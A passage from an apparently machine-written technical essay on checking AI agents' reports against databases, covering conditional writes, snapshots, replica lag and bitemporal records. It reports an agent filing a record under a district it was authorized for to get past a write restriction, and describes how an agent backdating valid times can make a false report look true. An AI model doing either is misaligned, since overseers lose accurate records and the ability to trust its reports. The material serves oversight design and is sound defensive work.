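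All of the 4.9% came from one model, Phi-4-mini, which wrote a version other than the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. The other two, Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B, had no unsafe writes in that set. All three are very small models, run in compressed form with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, had rates of 1.1% and 0.1%. The leading models of late 2026 would probably copy a two-digit number correctly almost every time.

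The harness already has the version token and can keep it with no extra work, so there is no good reason to make the model pass it along. If a tool does require this, a long random string is safer than a counter, because a miscopied string will almost never match the next version's token.

### Facts held in another system

One possible objection is that this works only for facts the database can look up when it writes. The shop's fraud checks may run at another company, and no database holds the customer's actual location, so adding conditions to the write can't cover either.

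A lock works well when the check depends on facts in another table of the same database. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* tested the deletion of a file that another job had just started to use, with the list of uses in a separate table. The researchers first extended the deletion's condition to check that table too. This worked if the job had already saved its entry, but if the job was still saving it when the deletion began, the deletion went through in all 100 trials. They then made both programs lock the file's record before doing anything else, and the unsafe deletions stopped. The median deletion time rose only slightly, from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. However, every program that adds an entry must take the lock, and a single one that doesn't will bring the hazard back.

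A conditional write gives weaker protection when another system holds the fact being checked. Zheng and colleagues tested a permission check in a separate service, followed by a write whose conditions did not include the permission. In 9.1% of the scripted decisions, the write was unsafe because the permission had been withdrawn after the check. When changes came at random times, the figure was at most 0.5%. They suggest, but did not test, having the other service issue a token for each decision, which the database would verify as part of the write. The database could then confirm that an approval exists, but it would still miss a withdrawal that had not yet reached it, so someone has to decide how long an approval should last.

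Some facts don't appear in anything the checker can read. Li and Wang (2026), in *TWS-V*, built a web page with two identical-looking controls, only one of which worked. In half the cases, they swapped the two controls after the agent had first seen them. The screenshots were byte-identical whether or not the controls had been swapped, so a check that compared screenshots approved all 40 clicks, 20 of them wrongly.

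No adjustment to a check based only on this screenshot could have helped. Let p be the probability that the checker approves the action given the screenshot. It wrongly approves the action with probability p when the controls have been swapped, and wrongly rejects it with probability 1 − p when they haven't. These error rates add up to 1, so making the check stricter only exchanges one kind of error for the other. To do better, the checker needs different evidence, such as the control's internal identity or the result after the action.

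The objection is therefore correct, but conditional writes are still useful in many cases. Addresses, refunds and access rights are mostly stored in ordinary records, and a company that cares about some outside fact can often arrange to have it recorded where the write takes place. Browsers could also work more like databases. Jiang and colleagues propose letting an agent submit a click with a precondition, so that the browser carries out the click only if the precondition still holds. Current browsers have no general way to do this.

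The overseer can use a condition to close the later gap as well. At noon the overseer approves order 4471 at version 18, and the warehouse's program prints the label only if the order is still at version 18. If the customer changes the address at 12:05, the version becomes 19 and the program doesn't print the label until somebody has checked the order again. This is easy because the approval depends on one record. If it also depended on the customer's balance and the number of bottles in stock, the overseer would need to know what all three records held at the same moment, and three queries run one after another don't guarantee that.

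## Snapshots: reading many records as they stood at one moment

An overseer who reads several records one after another can get a combination of values that the system never held at any one time. Suppose a shop has $100 in its checking account and $100 in its savings account, and an agent reports that the two hold $200 in total. The overseer reads the checking balance, but someone transfers $60 from checking to savings before the overseer reads the savings balance. The overseer then sees $100 and $160, which add up to $260, although the total was $200 throughout.

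| Time | Event | Checking | Savings | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Overseer reads checking and sees $100 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| 12:00:01 | Someone transfers $60 to savings | $40 | $160 | $200 |
| 12:00:02 | Overseer reads savings and sees $160 | $40 | $160 | $200 |

The overseer adds $100 to $160 and gets $260, so the agent's claim looks false. Both readings were accurate, and the accounts together held $200 the whole time.

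A false claim can pass in the same way. Suppose the agent had withdrawn $60 from savings without depositing it anywhere, leaving $100 in checking and $40 in savings. The overseer reads $100 in checking, someone transfers $60 from checking to savings, and the overseer then reads $100 in savings. The two readings add up to the $200 the agent reported, but the shop has only $140.

### Keeping old versions of each row

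A snapshot shows many records as they stood at one point in the system's history. A snapshot taken before the transfer shows $100 in each of the two accounts, and one taken after it shows $40 and $160. Both total $200, not the $260 you would get by reading the first account before the transfer and the second after it.

Most large databases provide snapshots through multiversion concurrency control. They keep old versions of each row (one record in a table), so a busy shop doesn't have to stop all writes whenever somebody checks its records. The method relies on transactions. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) describes a transaction as a group of actions that takes the database from one consistent state to another. The transfer is one transaction, and its two writes take effect together when it commits.

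When the transfer commits at 12:00:01, the database adds a new version of each row, $40 and $160, and keeps the old ones. A reader with a snapshot from 12:00:00 gets the newest version of each row committed by then. If that reader reads savings at 12:00:02, the database returns $100, because the $160 version was committed after the snapshot. The reader's total is $200, and the transfer didn't have to wait.

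The overseer may have to request a single snapshot for all its reads. Under PostgreSQL's default setting, each query gets its own snapshot, so balances read in two queries can still add up to $260, even inside one transaction. The overseer can avoid this by fetching both balances in one query or by using the stricter "repeatable read" setting, which uses one snapshot for the whole transaction.

### Snapshot isolation and one-at-a-time order

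Databases also use snapshots to control writes, under rules called snapshot isolation. Each transaction reads from a snapshot taken when it starts, plus its own changes. The database rejects its commit if another transaction has meanwhile committed a change to a record that this one also changed. Like a conditional write, this protects the records a transaction writes, but not those it only reads.

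Serializability is a stronger guarantee than snapshot isolation. A set of transactions is serializable if the result is equivalent to running them one at a time in some order, even though they overlapped. If every transaction leaves the database correct when it runs alone, a serializable database stays correct however many run at once. Berenson and colleagues showed that snapshot isolation prevents the three faults that the SQL standard uses to define its isolation levels, but still isn't serializable. Confusingly, Oracle's database calls snapshot isolation "serializable", as PostgreSQL did before version 9.1.

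AI agents working at the same time can produce results that they could not have produced by working one at a time, in any order. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded an example in *CoAgent* on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of computers. A faulty update had put three services on a bad image (a packaged version of a program). Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to create a canary of one of them, geo. A canary is a trial copy that later takes a small share of live traffic, and this one was supposed to use the same image as geo.

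Agent A listed the services and found three to repair. At 4.5 seconds, Agent B read geo's image, which was still the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary with that image. At 8.2 seconds, Agent A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. No alarm went off, because the canary would not receive traffic until the next release.

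Running the two jobs one after the other, in either order, could not have produced this result. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found four services to repair, including the canary. Snapshot isolation would have accepted both agents' work because they changed different records.

An overseer's verdict on B would depend on when the overseer looked. A snapshot at seven seconds shows geo and the canary with the same image, so the claim "the canary matches geo" passes. A snapshot at nine seconds shows different images, so the claim fails, although B did nothing in between. The later snapshot is more useful to whoever runs the release because it reveals the bad canary, but it is poor evidence that B misreported its work.

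Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently, but that seems too generous to Agent A, whose closing check listed the new canary. Agent A decided that the canary was outside the incident it had to fix. A more careful agent might have compared the canary's image with the bad image. Agent B would have needed a reason to look at geo again after finishing.

The researchers' remedy gives an agent that reason by notifying it when something it has read changes. In a run of the same case with notifications, B learned that geo had a new image and corrected the canary. The two jobs took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when run one after the other. Across ten pairs of tasks that the team designed to conflict, agents without coordination ended in an acceptable state in only 13% of trials.

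### A reader who changes nothing

The canary's final state was wrong, and an overseer could see that by looking at it. *A Read-Only Transaction Anomaly Under Snapshot Isolation* (Fekete, O'Neil and O'Neil, 2004) describes a case where the final state is correct but a reader's snapshot is inconsistent with it. People had widely assumed that this couldn't happen, because a snapshot shows one real moment and a reader changes nothing.

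In the example, a customer has a checking account and a savings account, both at 0. The bank allows overdrafts but charges a fee of 1 if a withdrawal takes the combined balance below zero. One transaction deposits 20 in savings, another withdraws 10 from checking, and a third only reads the two balances.

| Step | Event | Checking | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The withdrawal starts, and its snapshot shows 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
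| 2 | The deposit adds 20 to savings and commits | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | The reader starts, sees 0 and 20, and finishes | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | The withdrawal takes 10 plus the fee of 1 and commits | −11 | 20 |

Snapshot isolation allows all of this because the deposit and the withdrawal changed different records. The final balances are also reasonable, since they are the same as if the withdrawal had come first. The withdrawal would have taken checking to −10, the fee would have taken it to −11, and the deposit would then have put 20 in savings. If the deposit had come first, the 20 in savings would have covered the withdrawal, so there would have been no fee and checking would have ended at −10.

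But the reader saw the deposit and did not see the withdrawal. If the transactions ran one at a time, the deposit must have come before the reader and the reader before the withdrawal, so the deposit came before the withdrawal. The fee requires the withdrawal to come before the deposit, because the bank charged it on the basis that savings were empty. No order of the three transactions satisfies both conditions, although the deposit and withdrawal can be ordered without the reader. Brooker (2025), an engineer, discusses the case in *What Fekete's Anomaly Can Teach Us About Isolation* and recalls that he found it "spooky" when he first read about it.

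An overseer is normally a reader of this kind. Suppose an agent handled the withdrawal and reported, "I charged the fee because the accounts were empty." The overseer's snapshot shows 20 in savings before the 10 had left checking, so the fee looks like a mistake and the agent's explanation looks false. But the agent had read 0 in both accounts, and the bank's rules allow the final balances.

The snapshot was accurate, and it would be good evidence for a claim such as "savings held 20 at step 3". But the overseer wrongly inferred from it what the agent saw when it decided on the fee. To judge the fee, the overseer needs the values that the withdrawal read.

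Databases can prevent this anomaly. According to *Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases* (Cahill, Röhm and Fekete, 2008), programmers previously had to examine every pair of transactions for conflicts and then add artificial locks or writes to their applications. The paper instead changes the database's concurrency control to make snapshot databases serializable, an approach PostgreSQL adopted in version 9.1. PostgreSQL also has a "deferrable" option for read-only reports, which makes the reader wait until the database can provide a snapshot that can't take part in such an anomaly. In the bank example, the reader would wait for the withdrawal and then see −11 and 20. This protection covers only transactions that run at the serializable level, so the programs that make the deposit and the withdrawal have to use that level too.

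Whether these anomalies can occur depends on which records each program reads and which it writes. Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues report in *Making Snapshot Isolation Serializable* that TPC-C, a standard test that imitates a wholesaler's order processing, runs under snapshot isolation without any of them.

### Agents' read-only steps

Groups of AI agents have a related problem with steps that only read. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, Khan (2026) had three agents running on GPT-4o handle a support ticket. A reporter wrote the ticket, a triager read it and set a priority, and an engineer read both and wrote a resolution. Khan counted the sessions in which an agent completed a step using a record that another agent had changed since the first agent read it. This happened in 33 of 100 sessions with no protection,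 in none when agents locked records before reading them, and in 3 under snapshot isolation.

Khan's version of snapshot isolation was stricter than the usual one. Before an agent's write took effect, the software also checked whether the records the agent had read were still current, but it did this only for steps that wrote something. In the three failures, the reporter wrote the ticket twice. The triager read the first version and handed the work on without writing anything, so the software did not check the triager's read and raised no error.

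Khan designed the workload to produce conflicts, so the 3% figure doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But the gap in the rule matters for oversight because a verification query is read-only, so the database won't raise an error when an overseer approves an outdated value.

Outdated readings do the most damage when an agent's job is to assess something. In another of Khan's workloads, an editor wrote a definition in a shared document and a reviewer assessed it. Khan took cases where an agent had acted on an outdated reading, gave the agent the current value, and checked whether its decision changed. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, and the editor's in none of 100. The outdated reading in these cases was an empty document, so the reviewer's result isn't very surprising. In a more controlled test, where agents set a ticket's priority from either an old or a new description,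 the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases.

An overseer can close the gap by saving its verdict in the same database, with a conditional write that covers every record it read. Listing those records is easy for a program that always runs the same three queries, but harder for an AI overseer that explores freely. *S-Bus* builds the list automatically by logging each request an agent makes for a shared record, but on its main workload the log covered only 26.1% of what agents drew on in a single step. Agents often rely on text they fetched several steps earlier, so the log has to cover the whole session.

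### As-of queries

Because multiversion concurrency control keeps old versions of records, some databases that use it let a reader query the state at a chosen past time. This is called an as-of query. At noon, the overseer of order 4471 could use one to look up the delivery address as of 10:00:21, one second after the agent's write.

On the morning when the write worked, the snapshot query returns "12 Mill Lane", even though the customer has since changed the address to "9 High Street". On the morning when the write failed, it returns the old address, even though the clerk corrected it at 10:40. The snapshot query therefore leads to the right conclusion about the write on both mornings, whereas an ordinary query at noon led to the wrong one.

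An as-of query still doesn't show who wrote the address, which the customer could have entered at 10:00:19. It also relies on the clocks agreeing. If the harness's clock is five seconds slow, the agent reports its 10:00:20 write as happening at 10:00:15. An overseer who queries the address as of 10:00:16 gets the old one and rejects a true claim. The harness can avoid this by reading the write's commit time from the database and including it in the report. The query also returns what the database held at 10:00:21, including any error that somebody later corrected.

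The main limit is that old versions take up space, so databases delete them after a retention period. These were the default periods for four widely used databases according to their makers' documentation in 2025:

| Database | Default retention | State at 10:00:21, seen at noon | Seen at noon the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle Database | 15 minutes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Google Spanner | 1 hour | Gone | Gone |
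| Snowflake | 1 day | Available | Gone |
| Google BigQuery | 7 days | Available | Available |

Oracle's figure is a target, so the database may keep old versions longer if it has room or delete them sooner if it runs short. A customer can lengthen Spanner's period to seven days and, on the more expensive editions, Snowflake's to 90 days, or shorten BigQuery's to two. Because the owner can change the setting, an overseer should check it on the actual database before relying on it. PostgreSQL has no built-in as-of query for ordinary tables, and it can clear out an old version as soon as no running transaction could need it.

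The two longest periods in the table, for Snowflake and BigQuery, are less useful than they look. Both systems are mainly for analysing data, and many companies fill them with copies from a live database every hour or every night. An as-of query for 10:00:21 then shows what the copy held at that time, but the copy may not have updated order 4471 since midnight. The check would then reject a true claim about a later change, even though the query worked correctly.

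Some things, such as the list of programs running on a computer, have no old versions to query. *CoAgent* handles these by running the listing command after every change its agents make and saving the output. A later request for the list at an earlier moment returns the last output saved before that moment. This requires one extra read per write, and it would miss a program that crashed by itself between two of the agents' changes.

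### Copies that lag behind

Live databases have copies too. A large shop often runs one main database that accepts writes and several replicas that handle some of the reads. Each change reaches the replicas after a delay, which is often well under a second but can grow to minutes when the system is busy.

Suppose the main database accepts "12 Mill Lane" at 10:00:20 and the overseer checks at 10:00:22 through a replica that is five seconds behind. The replica returns the old address. The agent's report was true and nobody has changed the order since, but the claim fails because the overseer checked before the update reached the replica. The replica may well provide a consistent snapshot, with every record as it stood at 10:00:17, but the overseer doesn't know that the snapshot is from that time.

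The agent could re-read the address and honestly confirm it. Many systems guarantee that a user who has just changed a record will see the change in later reads, a property called "read your writes". But the guarantee usually applies only within one user's session, so the agent sees the new address while the overseer, in a different session, sees the old one. Khan calls this disagreement between replicas a "split view".

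Waiting a minute before checking makes the lag less of a problem, but it also gives customers and clerks a minute to change the order. Reading from the main database avoids the lag without the wait, but adds load to the shop's busiest machine. Alternatively, the main database can return its position in the sequence of changes when it accepts the write, say change number 90,412. The agent includes that number in its report, and the overseer's replica answers only after it has applied change 90,412, so the overseer waits no longer than necessary. If the replica has also applied later changes by the time it answers, the result will include them, and only an as-of query can remove them.

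### Services that share no snapshot

All of these methods need one database that controls the order of the changes, but an agent's work often involves several organisations. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads the stock level in its company's database, looks up a supplier's certificate, applies the company's spending policy and checks that a manager has approved the purchase. The database can guarantee that the purchase fits with the stock level, but it can't guarantee that the certificate was still valid at that moment. Checking that the certificate file hasn't changed doesn't help, because the issuer can revoke a certificate without changing the file.

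He and Yu propose that each outside service guarantee that its answer won't change until the purchase is committed to the database. Their prototype prevented every fault they injected and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit. This suits a company that runs its own policy and approval systems, but an overseer checking a courier's and a bank's websites can't make either site keep its answers unchanged.

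Computer scientists have known for decades how to take a snapshot without a shared clock, provided that everyone cooperates. Chandy and Lamport, whose definition of a stable property came up earlier, published a method that uses special messages called markers. Each process (a running program) can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives. The method works like this:

1. One or more processes record their own state. Each then sends a marker along every outgoing channel, before any further messages.
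2. A process that receives a marker and has not yet recorded its state does so at once. It records the channel that brought the marker as empty, and sends markers along its own outgoing channels.
3. A process that receives a marker after recording its state records what was in transit on that channel, namely the messages that arrived after it recorded its state and before the marker.
4. Someone collects all the recorded states and puts them together.

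Suppose two banks hold $100 each, and the first sends $60 to the second. Someone who reads the first bank's balance just after the money leaves and the second's just before it arrives finds $40 and $100, so $60 seems to be missing. Now suppose the banks use markers and record their balances at those same two moments. The first bank's marker follows the $60 along the channel, so the second bank receives the $60 after recording its balance but before the marker arrives. It therefore records the $60 as money in transit, and the total is $40 + $100 + $60, the correct $200.

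The method fails if channels lose messages or deliver them out of order. If the marker overtook the $60, the second bank would record the channel as empty, and the total would again be $140. Every process must also record its own state when a marker arrives, pass markers on and hand over what it recorded. A courier, a bank and an email provider do none of this for a customer's overseer. Their websites show one account at a time and don't show which messages are on their way to another company.

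Even with full cooperation, the recorded combination may never have existed. Chandy and Lamport give an example in which it matches none of the states the system passed through. They prove only that the system could have reached the recorded state from its state when recording began, and could then have gone on to its state when recording ended. This is enough to detect a stable property, but not to confirm that the address was 12 Mill Lane while the balance was $40.

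For a few records on separate services, an overseer can sometimes get a consistent view by reading all the records with their version tokens, and then reading them all again. If every token is the same in both rounds and the services never reuse tokens, no record changed between its two readings, so all the values were current at the moment between the rounds. In the transfer at the start of this section, the second round would show a new version of the checking account, and the overseer would know to start again.

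On a busy system, the overseer may have to start again many times. Many websites also show no version tokens, so the overseer can only compare values, which is weaker evidence. Repeated reading can only establish what was true while the overseer was reading. To find out what three separate services held at ten o'clock, the overseer needs whatever dated history each service has kept.

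## Records with two timelines: what was true and what was recorded

A dated history of order 4471 could list either the correct address at each time or the address the shop's database held at that time. The two lists differ when somebody enters a change late or incorrectly. An overseer who consults the wrong list can then blame an agent for a write that worked, or credit it with one that failed.

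### Valid time and transaction time

*A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985) distinguishes when a fact was true from when it was recorded, using an example from a university's staff records. Merrie, an associate professor, became a full professor on 1 December 1982, but the university did not record the promotion until 15 December. A colleague, Tom, arrived on 5 December. A query for Merrie's rank on the day Tom arrived returns "associate" from the database as it stood on 10 December and "full" from the database as it stood on 20 December. The database worked correctly both times, but on 10 December it did not yet include the promotion.

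*The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) contains the definitions most people now use. The valid time of a fact is when it is true "in the modeled reality", and users usually supply it. Its transaction time is when it is current in the database and a reader can retrieve it. The database generates transaction times. They cannot extend into the future, and nobody can change past ones. A table with neither kind of time is a snapshot relation, and a table with exactly one of each is bitemporal.

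A delivery address is meant to describe where the customer wants the parcel sent. The valid time of "12 Mill Lane" is the period during which the parcel should go there, regardless of which address the database held.

A true report can also look false when a record's valid time starts in the future. Suppose a customer wants parcels sent to an office starting Monday. The agent enters the office address with a valid time that starts that day and reports that it has changed the address. An overseer who looks up the current address before Monday finds the old one, although the write worked.

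Snodgrass and Ahn also describe user-defined time, which covers dates that the database stores without interpreting, such as the date printed on a promotion letter. Many tables have a "last updated" column that the application fills in. This is user-defined time, even though it looks like transaction time. If the agent's own tool fills in the column, the date is no better evidence than the agent's report.

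### Order 4471 in six rows

In a bitemporal version of the shop's table, each row holds an address and two periods, one for when the address was right and one for when the database treated the row as current. A period usually includes its start and excludes its end, a convention the PostgreSQL wiki describes, so at exactly 10:40:00 one row stops applying and the next one starts.

Take the morning when the agent's write worked, and add a correction at 11:30:

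1. At 09:00 the customer places the order. The database opens row 1 with the old address and leaves both end times blank.
2. At 10:00:20 the agent writes "12 Mill Lane". The database closes row 1 by filling in the end of its recorded period. It opens row 2, which limits the old address to the time before 10:00:20, and row 3, which holds "12 Mill Lane" from 10:00:20 onwards.
3. At 10:40 the customer enters "9 High Street". The database closes row 3. It opens row 4, in which Mill Lane applies only until 10:40, and row 5 for the new address.
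4. At 11:30 a clerk learns that the address in force from 10:00:20 to 10:40 should have read "12 Mill Road". The database closes row 4 and opens row 6, which holds the corrected address for the same period.

| Row | Address | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded from | Recorded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old address | 09:00 | (open) | 09:00 | 10:00:20 |
| 2 | Old address | 09:00 | 10:00:20 | 10:00:20 | (open) |
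| 3 | 12 Mill Lane | 10:00:20 | (open) | 10:00:20 | 10:40 |
| 4 | 12 Mill Lane | 10:00:20 | 10:40 | 10:40 | 11:30 |
| 5 | 9 High Street | 10:40 | (open) | 10:40 | (open) |
| 6 | 12 Mill Road | 10:00:20 | 10:40 | 11:30 | (open) |

Closing a row only fills in one blank. Row 1 still gives the old address an open-ended valid period, because that is what the database held before 10:00:20. At noon, two rows still contain "12 Mill Lane".

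A query on this table needs two times, a valid time v and a recorded time r. The answer is the address in the row whose valid period contains v and whose recorded period contains r. No two rows overlap in both periods, so at most one row can qualify.

| Question | Matching row | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The address at 10:01, as recorded at 10:01 | 3 | 12 Mill Lane |
| The address at 10:01, as recorded at 11:00 | 4 | 12 Mill Lane |
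| The address at 10:01, as recorded now (noon) | 6 | 12 Mill Road |
| The address at noon, as recorded now | 5 | 9 High Street |
| The address at noon, as recorded at 10:01 | 3 | 12 Mill Lane |

To check whether the agent's write took effect, the overseer should look up the address at 10:01 as it was recorded at 10:01, which matches the agent's report. To check whether that address was right, the overseer should look up the address at 10:01 as it is recorded now, which shows that the agent's address was wrong, at least according to the clerk.

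That still doesn't settle who made the mistake. If the shop's instruction named Mill Lane, the agent did what the shop asked. If the instruction named Mill Road, the agent's report is accurate but its work was wrong. The table doesn't contain the instruction, so the overseer has to find it elsewhere.

On the other morning, the agent's write failed and a clerk typed "12 Mill Lane" at 10:40. The clerk might reasonably backdate that entry to 10:00:20, since the customer had wanted that address all along. If so, the records as they stood at noon show "12 Mill Lane" as the address at 10:01, which matches the agent's false report. The records as they stood at 10:01 still show the old address, because the clerk can choose the valid time but not the transaction time.

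### Why one timeline is not enough

A table that keeps only transaction time gives the same information as the as-of queries described earlier. It would show the old address, then "12 Mill Lane", then "9 High Street", with the time of each change, which is enough to confirm the agent's write. However, as Snodgrass and Ahn point out, such a table cannot record a retroactive change or correct an error in a past row. At 11:30 the clerk could only leave the mistake alone or enter "12 Mill Road" as the current address, which would replace "9 High Street" and misdirect the parcel.

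The entries that a single-timeline record keeps are ambiguous. "12 Mill Lane until 10:40, then 9 High Street" could mean that the customer changed their mind at 10:40, in which case the agent's address was right for nearly forty minutes. It could also mean that the customer noticed at 10:40 that the address had been wrong from the start. An overseer judging the agent's work needs to know which happened, but the rows are identical in both cases.

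A table that keeps only valid time has the opposite fault. The clerk's correction replaces "12 Mill Lane" with "12 Mill Road" for the period from 10:00:20 to 10:40, leaving no record of the old value. At noon the overseer checks the table against a report that "12 Mill Lane" was written, and rejects the report even though it is true.

An ordinary audit log entry, such as "11:30, clerk changed 12 Mill Lane to 12 Mill Road", shows who made the change and when, but often not which period the new address covers. The overseer would also have to work through the entries to find out what the table held at 10:01, whereas a bitemporal table returns that in one query. However, the six rows above don't show who wrote them, so a shop that wants to check agents should add a column for the writer or keep a log as well.

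### What databases support in 2026

The 2011 version of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, includes both timelines under different names. According to a University of Arizona page, the standard's "application-time period tables" correspond to valid time and its "system-versioned tables" to transaction time. The names vary a good deal elsewhere. PGCon's *Temporal Databases* (2019), a set of conference slides, lists five pairs, including "actual time" and "record time", and "stated time" and "logged time". It also has the clearest short definitions, calling valid time the "history of the thing" and transaction time the "history of the database".

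IBM's Db2 and MariaDB support both kinds of table and let a single table be both. Microsoft's SQL Server supports only system-versioned tables, so its users have to manage valid time in ordinary columns. Among newer databases, Datomic records transaction time, and XTDB records both transaction time and valid time.

PostgreSQL is further behind. Version 18 added foreign keys that take time into account, so a database can require, for example, that a customer's account exists for the whole period of an order. According to *Waiting for PostgreSQL 18*, the feature uses its own range types because PostgreSQL doesn't yet have the standard's "periods". The PostgreSQL wiki describes work on both application time and system time as ongoing.

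On 15 September 2026, late in the testing period, PostgreSQL's developers withdrew a version 19 command that would have made valid-time changes much easier. A developer had committed the command, FOR PORTION OF, on 1 April, and PostgreSQL had announced it with the first beta. *Waiting for PostgreSQL 19* explains that the command changes a fact for part of its valid period and inserts new rows for the rest, so programmers don't have to split the row by hand.

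The reason bears directly on agents' reports. *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* (2026) reproduces the fault with a racing driver's contract, stored as one row for McLaren from 2007 to 2013:

1. One session changes the team to Ferrari for 2007 to 2010 and has not yet committed.
2. Another session tries to change the team to Williams for 2011 to 2012. It finds the same row and waits.
3. The first session commits. The original row now covers only 2007 to 2010, and a new row holds McLaren for 2010 to 2013.
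4. The waiting session re-checks the original row, which no longer matches, and it can't see the new row because that row did not exist when its statement began.
5. The database reports that it updated 0 rows. It raises no error, and the Williams change is not in the table.

A carelessly written harness could report this to the agent as success, as it could with a conditional write that changes no records. But here the write fails even though the two sessions were changing different years. Locking the period first avoids the problem, but only if every program does it. Another developer suggested raising an error so that programs would retry. The developer who had committed the feature did not find it convincing with that limitation.

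PostgreSQL users can still keep bitemporal records with their own columns and triggers (small programs that the database runs when a table changes), but they then have to handle cases like this one correctly themselves.

### What an agent knew when it decided

Bitemporal records can also help an auditor assess the agent's judgement. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, argues that an auditor usually needs to know what an agent believed when it made a decision, not what it believes now. If the agent once held a fact and now holds the opposite, the world may have changed since the decision, or somebody may have corrected a mistake. With only one timeline, an auditor can't tell whether the decision was right when the agent made it and later went out of date, or rested on false information from the start.

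Banu defines the agent's belief state at a pair of times (v, r) as the set of facts whose valid period contains v and whose recorded period contains r. This applies the query from the six-row table to the agent's whole memory. Banu's software never edits a fact. To correct one, it closes its record and adds a new record that points to the old one.

However, a store can show only what the agent could have looked up, which is more than it knew. In the race described earlier, the customer edited order 4471 between the agent's read and its write. An auditor who sets r just before the write finds the edit and concludes that the agent ignored it. The agent never saw the edit, so r should be the time of the read.

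Banu's software deals with this by saving the query, the facts it returned and the time of the read whenever a workflow step reads the store. In one demonstration, a later step corrects an assumption that an earlier step had relied on, and the auditor can still recover the original assumption. The demonstrations show that the method can run, but they don't measure how often it would change an auditor's verdict.

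The same approach resolves the snapshot example, where an agent charged a bank fee of 1 because both accounts were empty and an overseer later saw 20 in savings. Both recorded balances were 0 when the withdrawal took its snapshot, as the agent had reported.

### Rules need a history too

Suppose the agent refunds $40 on order 4471 at 10:05, when the shop lets agents refund up to $50. At 11:00 a manager lowers the limit to $30. An overseer who checks the refund against the current limit at noon will wrongly conclude that the agent broke the rule. A complete history of the order wouldn't help, because the change was to the limit.

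In *Quipu*, Brown (2026) argues that bitemporal databases usually keep two timelines for data but only the latest version of everything else, so nobody can look up what the rules allowed last Tuesday. Quipu, a database that agents write to, keeps both timelines for its rules, its labels of how far to trust each source, and its decisions to accept or refuse a write.

Brown tested it with a scripted sequence of writes in which one rule changed partway through. The database accepted 50 writes and refused 6. When Brown re-ran the 50 acceptances against the data and rules in force at the time, all were accepted again, but under the amended rule all were violations. Brown wrote both the amendment and the script, so the result doesn't show how often a rule change would mislead a real auditor, only that a single amendment can make every earlier acceptance look wrong.

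The six refusals were harder to re-check. Quipu undoes a refused write and keeps only the verdict, so Brown had no attempted change to test again. He could confirm which rules had applied in each case, but not that they justified the refusal.

Rules can also have a valid time that differs from their transaction time. If the manager enters the $30 limit at 11:00 and dates it from 09:00, the refund broke the limit according to the shop's current records. But the limit recorded at 10:05 was still $50, and the agent could only have obeyed that one. The shop may want the $10 back, but it has no reason to trust the agent less.

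### Queries that leave out a time

An overseer has to supply both times, because a query that omits one can return a plausible but wrong answer. If the shop keeps the six rows in an ordinary table and the overseer asks only for addresses valid at 10:01, the query returns rows 1, 3, 4 and 6. A program that takes the first result gets the old address, and one that takes the last gets "12 Mill Road".

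AI overseers that write their own queries can make this mistake. In *Deterministic Legal Agents*, de Martim (2025) warns that an agent searching a database of laws may leave out the date condition and get back a well-formed answer from the wrong period. The paper proposes giving the agent a fixed set of operations, such as "retrieve the version of this provision valid on this date", so that it never writes the query itself. The paper is a specification and reports no tests, but the advice is easy to follow. A shop could give its overseer one function that returns an order's address and requires both times as inputs.

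*A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) describes a store that keeps both timelines for everything a user tells the agent, so "I take no medication" in January and a new prescription in March can both stay on record. An update closes the old version's transaction time but leaves its valid time open. The agent's tool for searching the past filters by valid time, so versions the user has since replaced will pass the filter unless something also sets the transaction time.

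Niksarli and Baheti tested retrieval on questions about conversations, counting a search as successful if the answer appeared among the first ten results. Of ten questions that involved reasoning about dates, two had no memory old enough to return. On the other eight, ordinary search found the answer five times and search with the time filter found it three times. They attribute the filtered search's lower score to the software fetching 100 similar memories before applying the time filter. Eight questions are too few to establish much, but an overseer shouldn't rely on similarity search when it can look up a record by its order number.

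### Who supplies the times

Whoever writes a record chooses its valid time, and sometimes that is the agent. Suppose the agent's write fails at 10:00:20. At 11:50 the agent notices, enters "12 Mill Lane" and dates the entry from 10:00:20. This may be honest, since the customer did want that address from then on. But anyone who checks only the valid times at noon will conclude that the agent's 10:00:30 report was true, when the transaction time of 11:50 shows it was false. An agent can reasonably supply valid times, but the shop should never let it supply transaction times or change the triggers that produce them. Someone with administrator access can often rewrite even transaction times, so some companies use logs that make tampering evident.

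A bitemporal store can also keep an accurate history of a false record. In a separate test, Brown had four Claude models enter five records, with three trials per model and only the database's refusals for guidance. One household belonged to a district that the agent was not authorized to write to. In one of the twelve trials, an agent running on Haiku 4.5 filed that household under a district it was authorized to write to. Quipu accepted the record because no rule stated which district each household belonged to. Its history would show when the agent wrote the record, but not that the record was false.

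Clocks that disagree can also mislead an as-of query, though the errors are smaller. The valid time often comes from the harness's clock and the transaction time from the database's, so a slow harness clock makes every honest, promptly recorded write look slightly backdated. An overseer checking for backdating needs to allow some margin for this.

Some databases also date a change from before it was committed. SQL Server stamps each row with the time its transaction began. If the agent's transaction begins at 10:00:20 and commits at 10:00:26, a query at noon for the address as recorded at 10:00:22 returns the new address, "12 Mill Lane", although another program that read the last committed address at 10:00:22 would have got the old one. The difference rarely matters for a claim about what happened by 10:01, but it can matter a great deal when the overseer is trying to reconstruct what a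 second agent saw.

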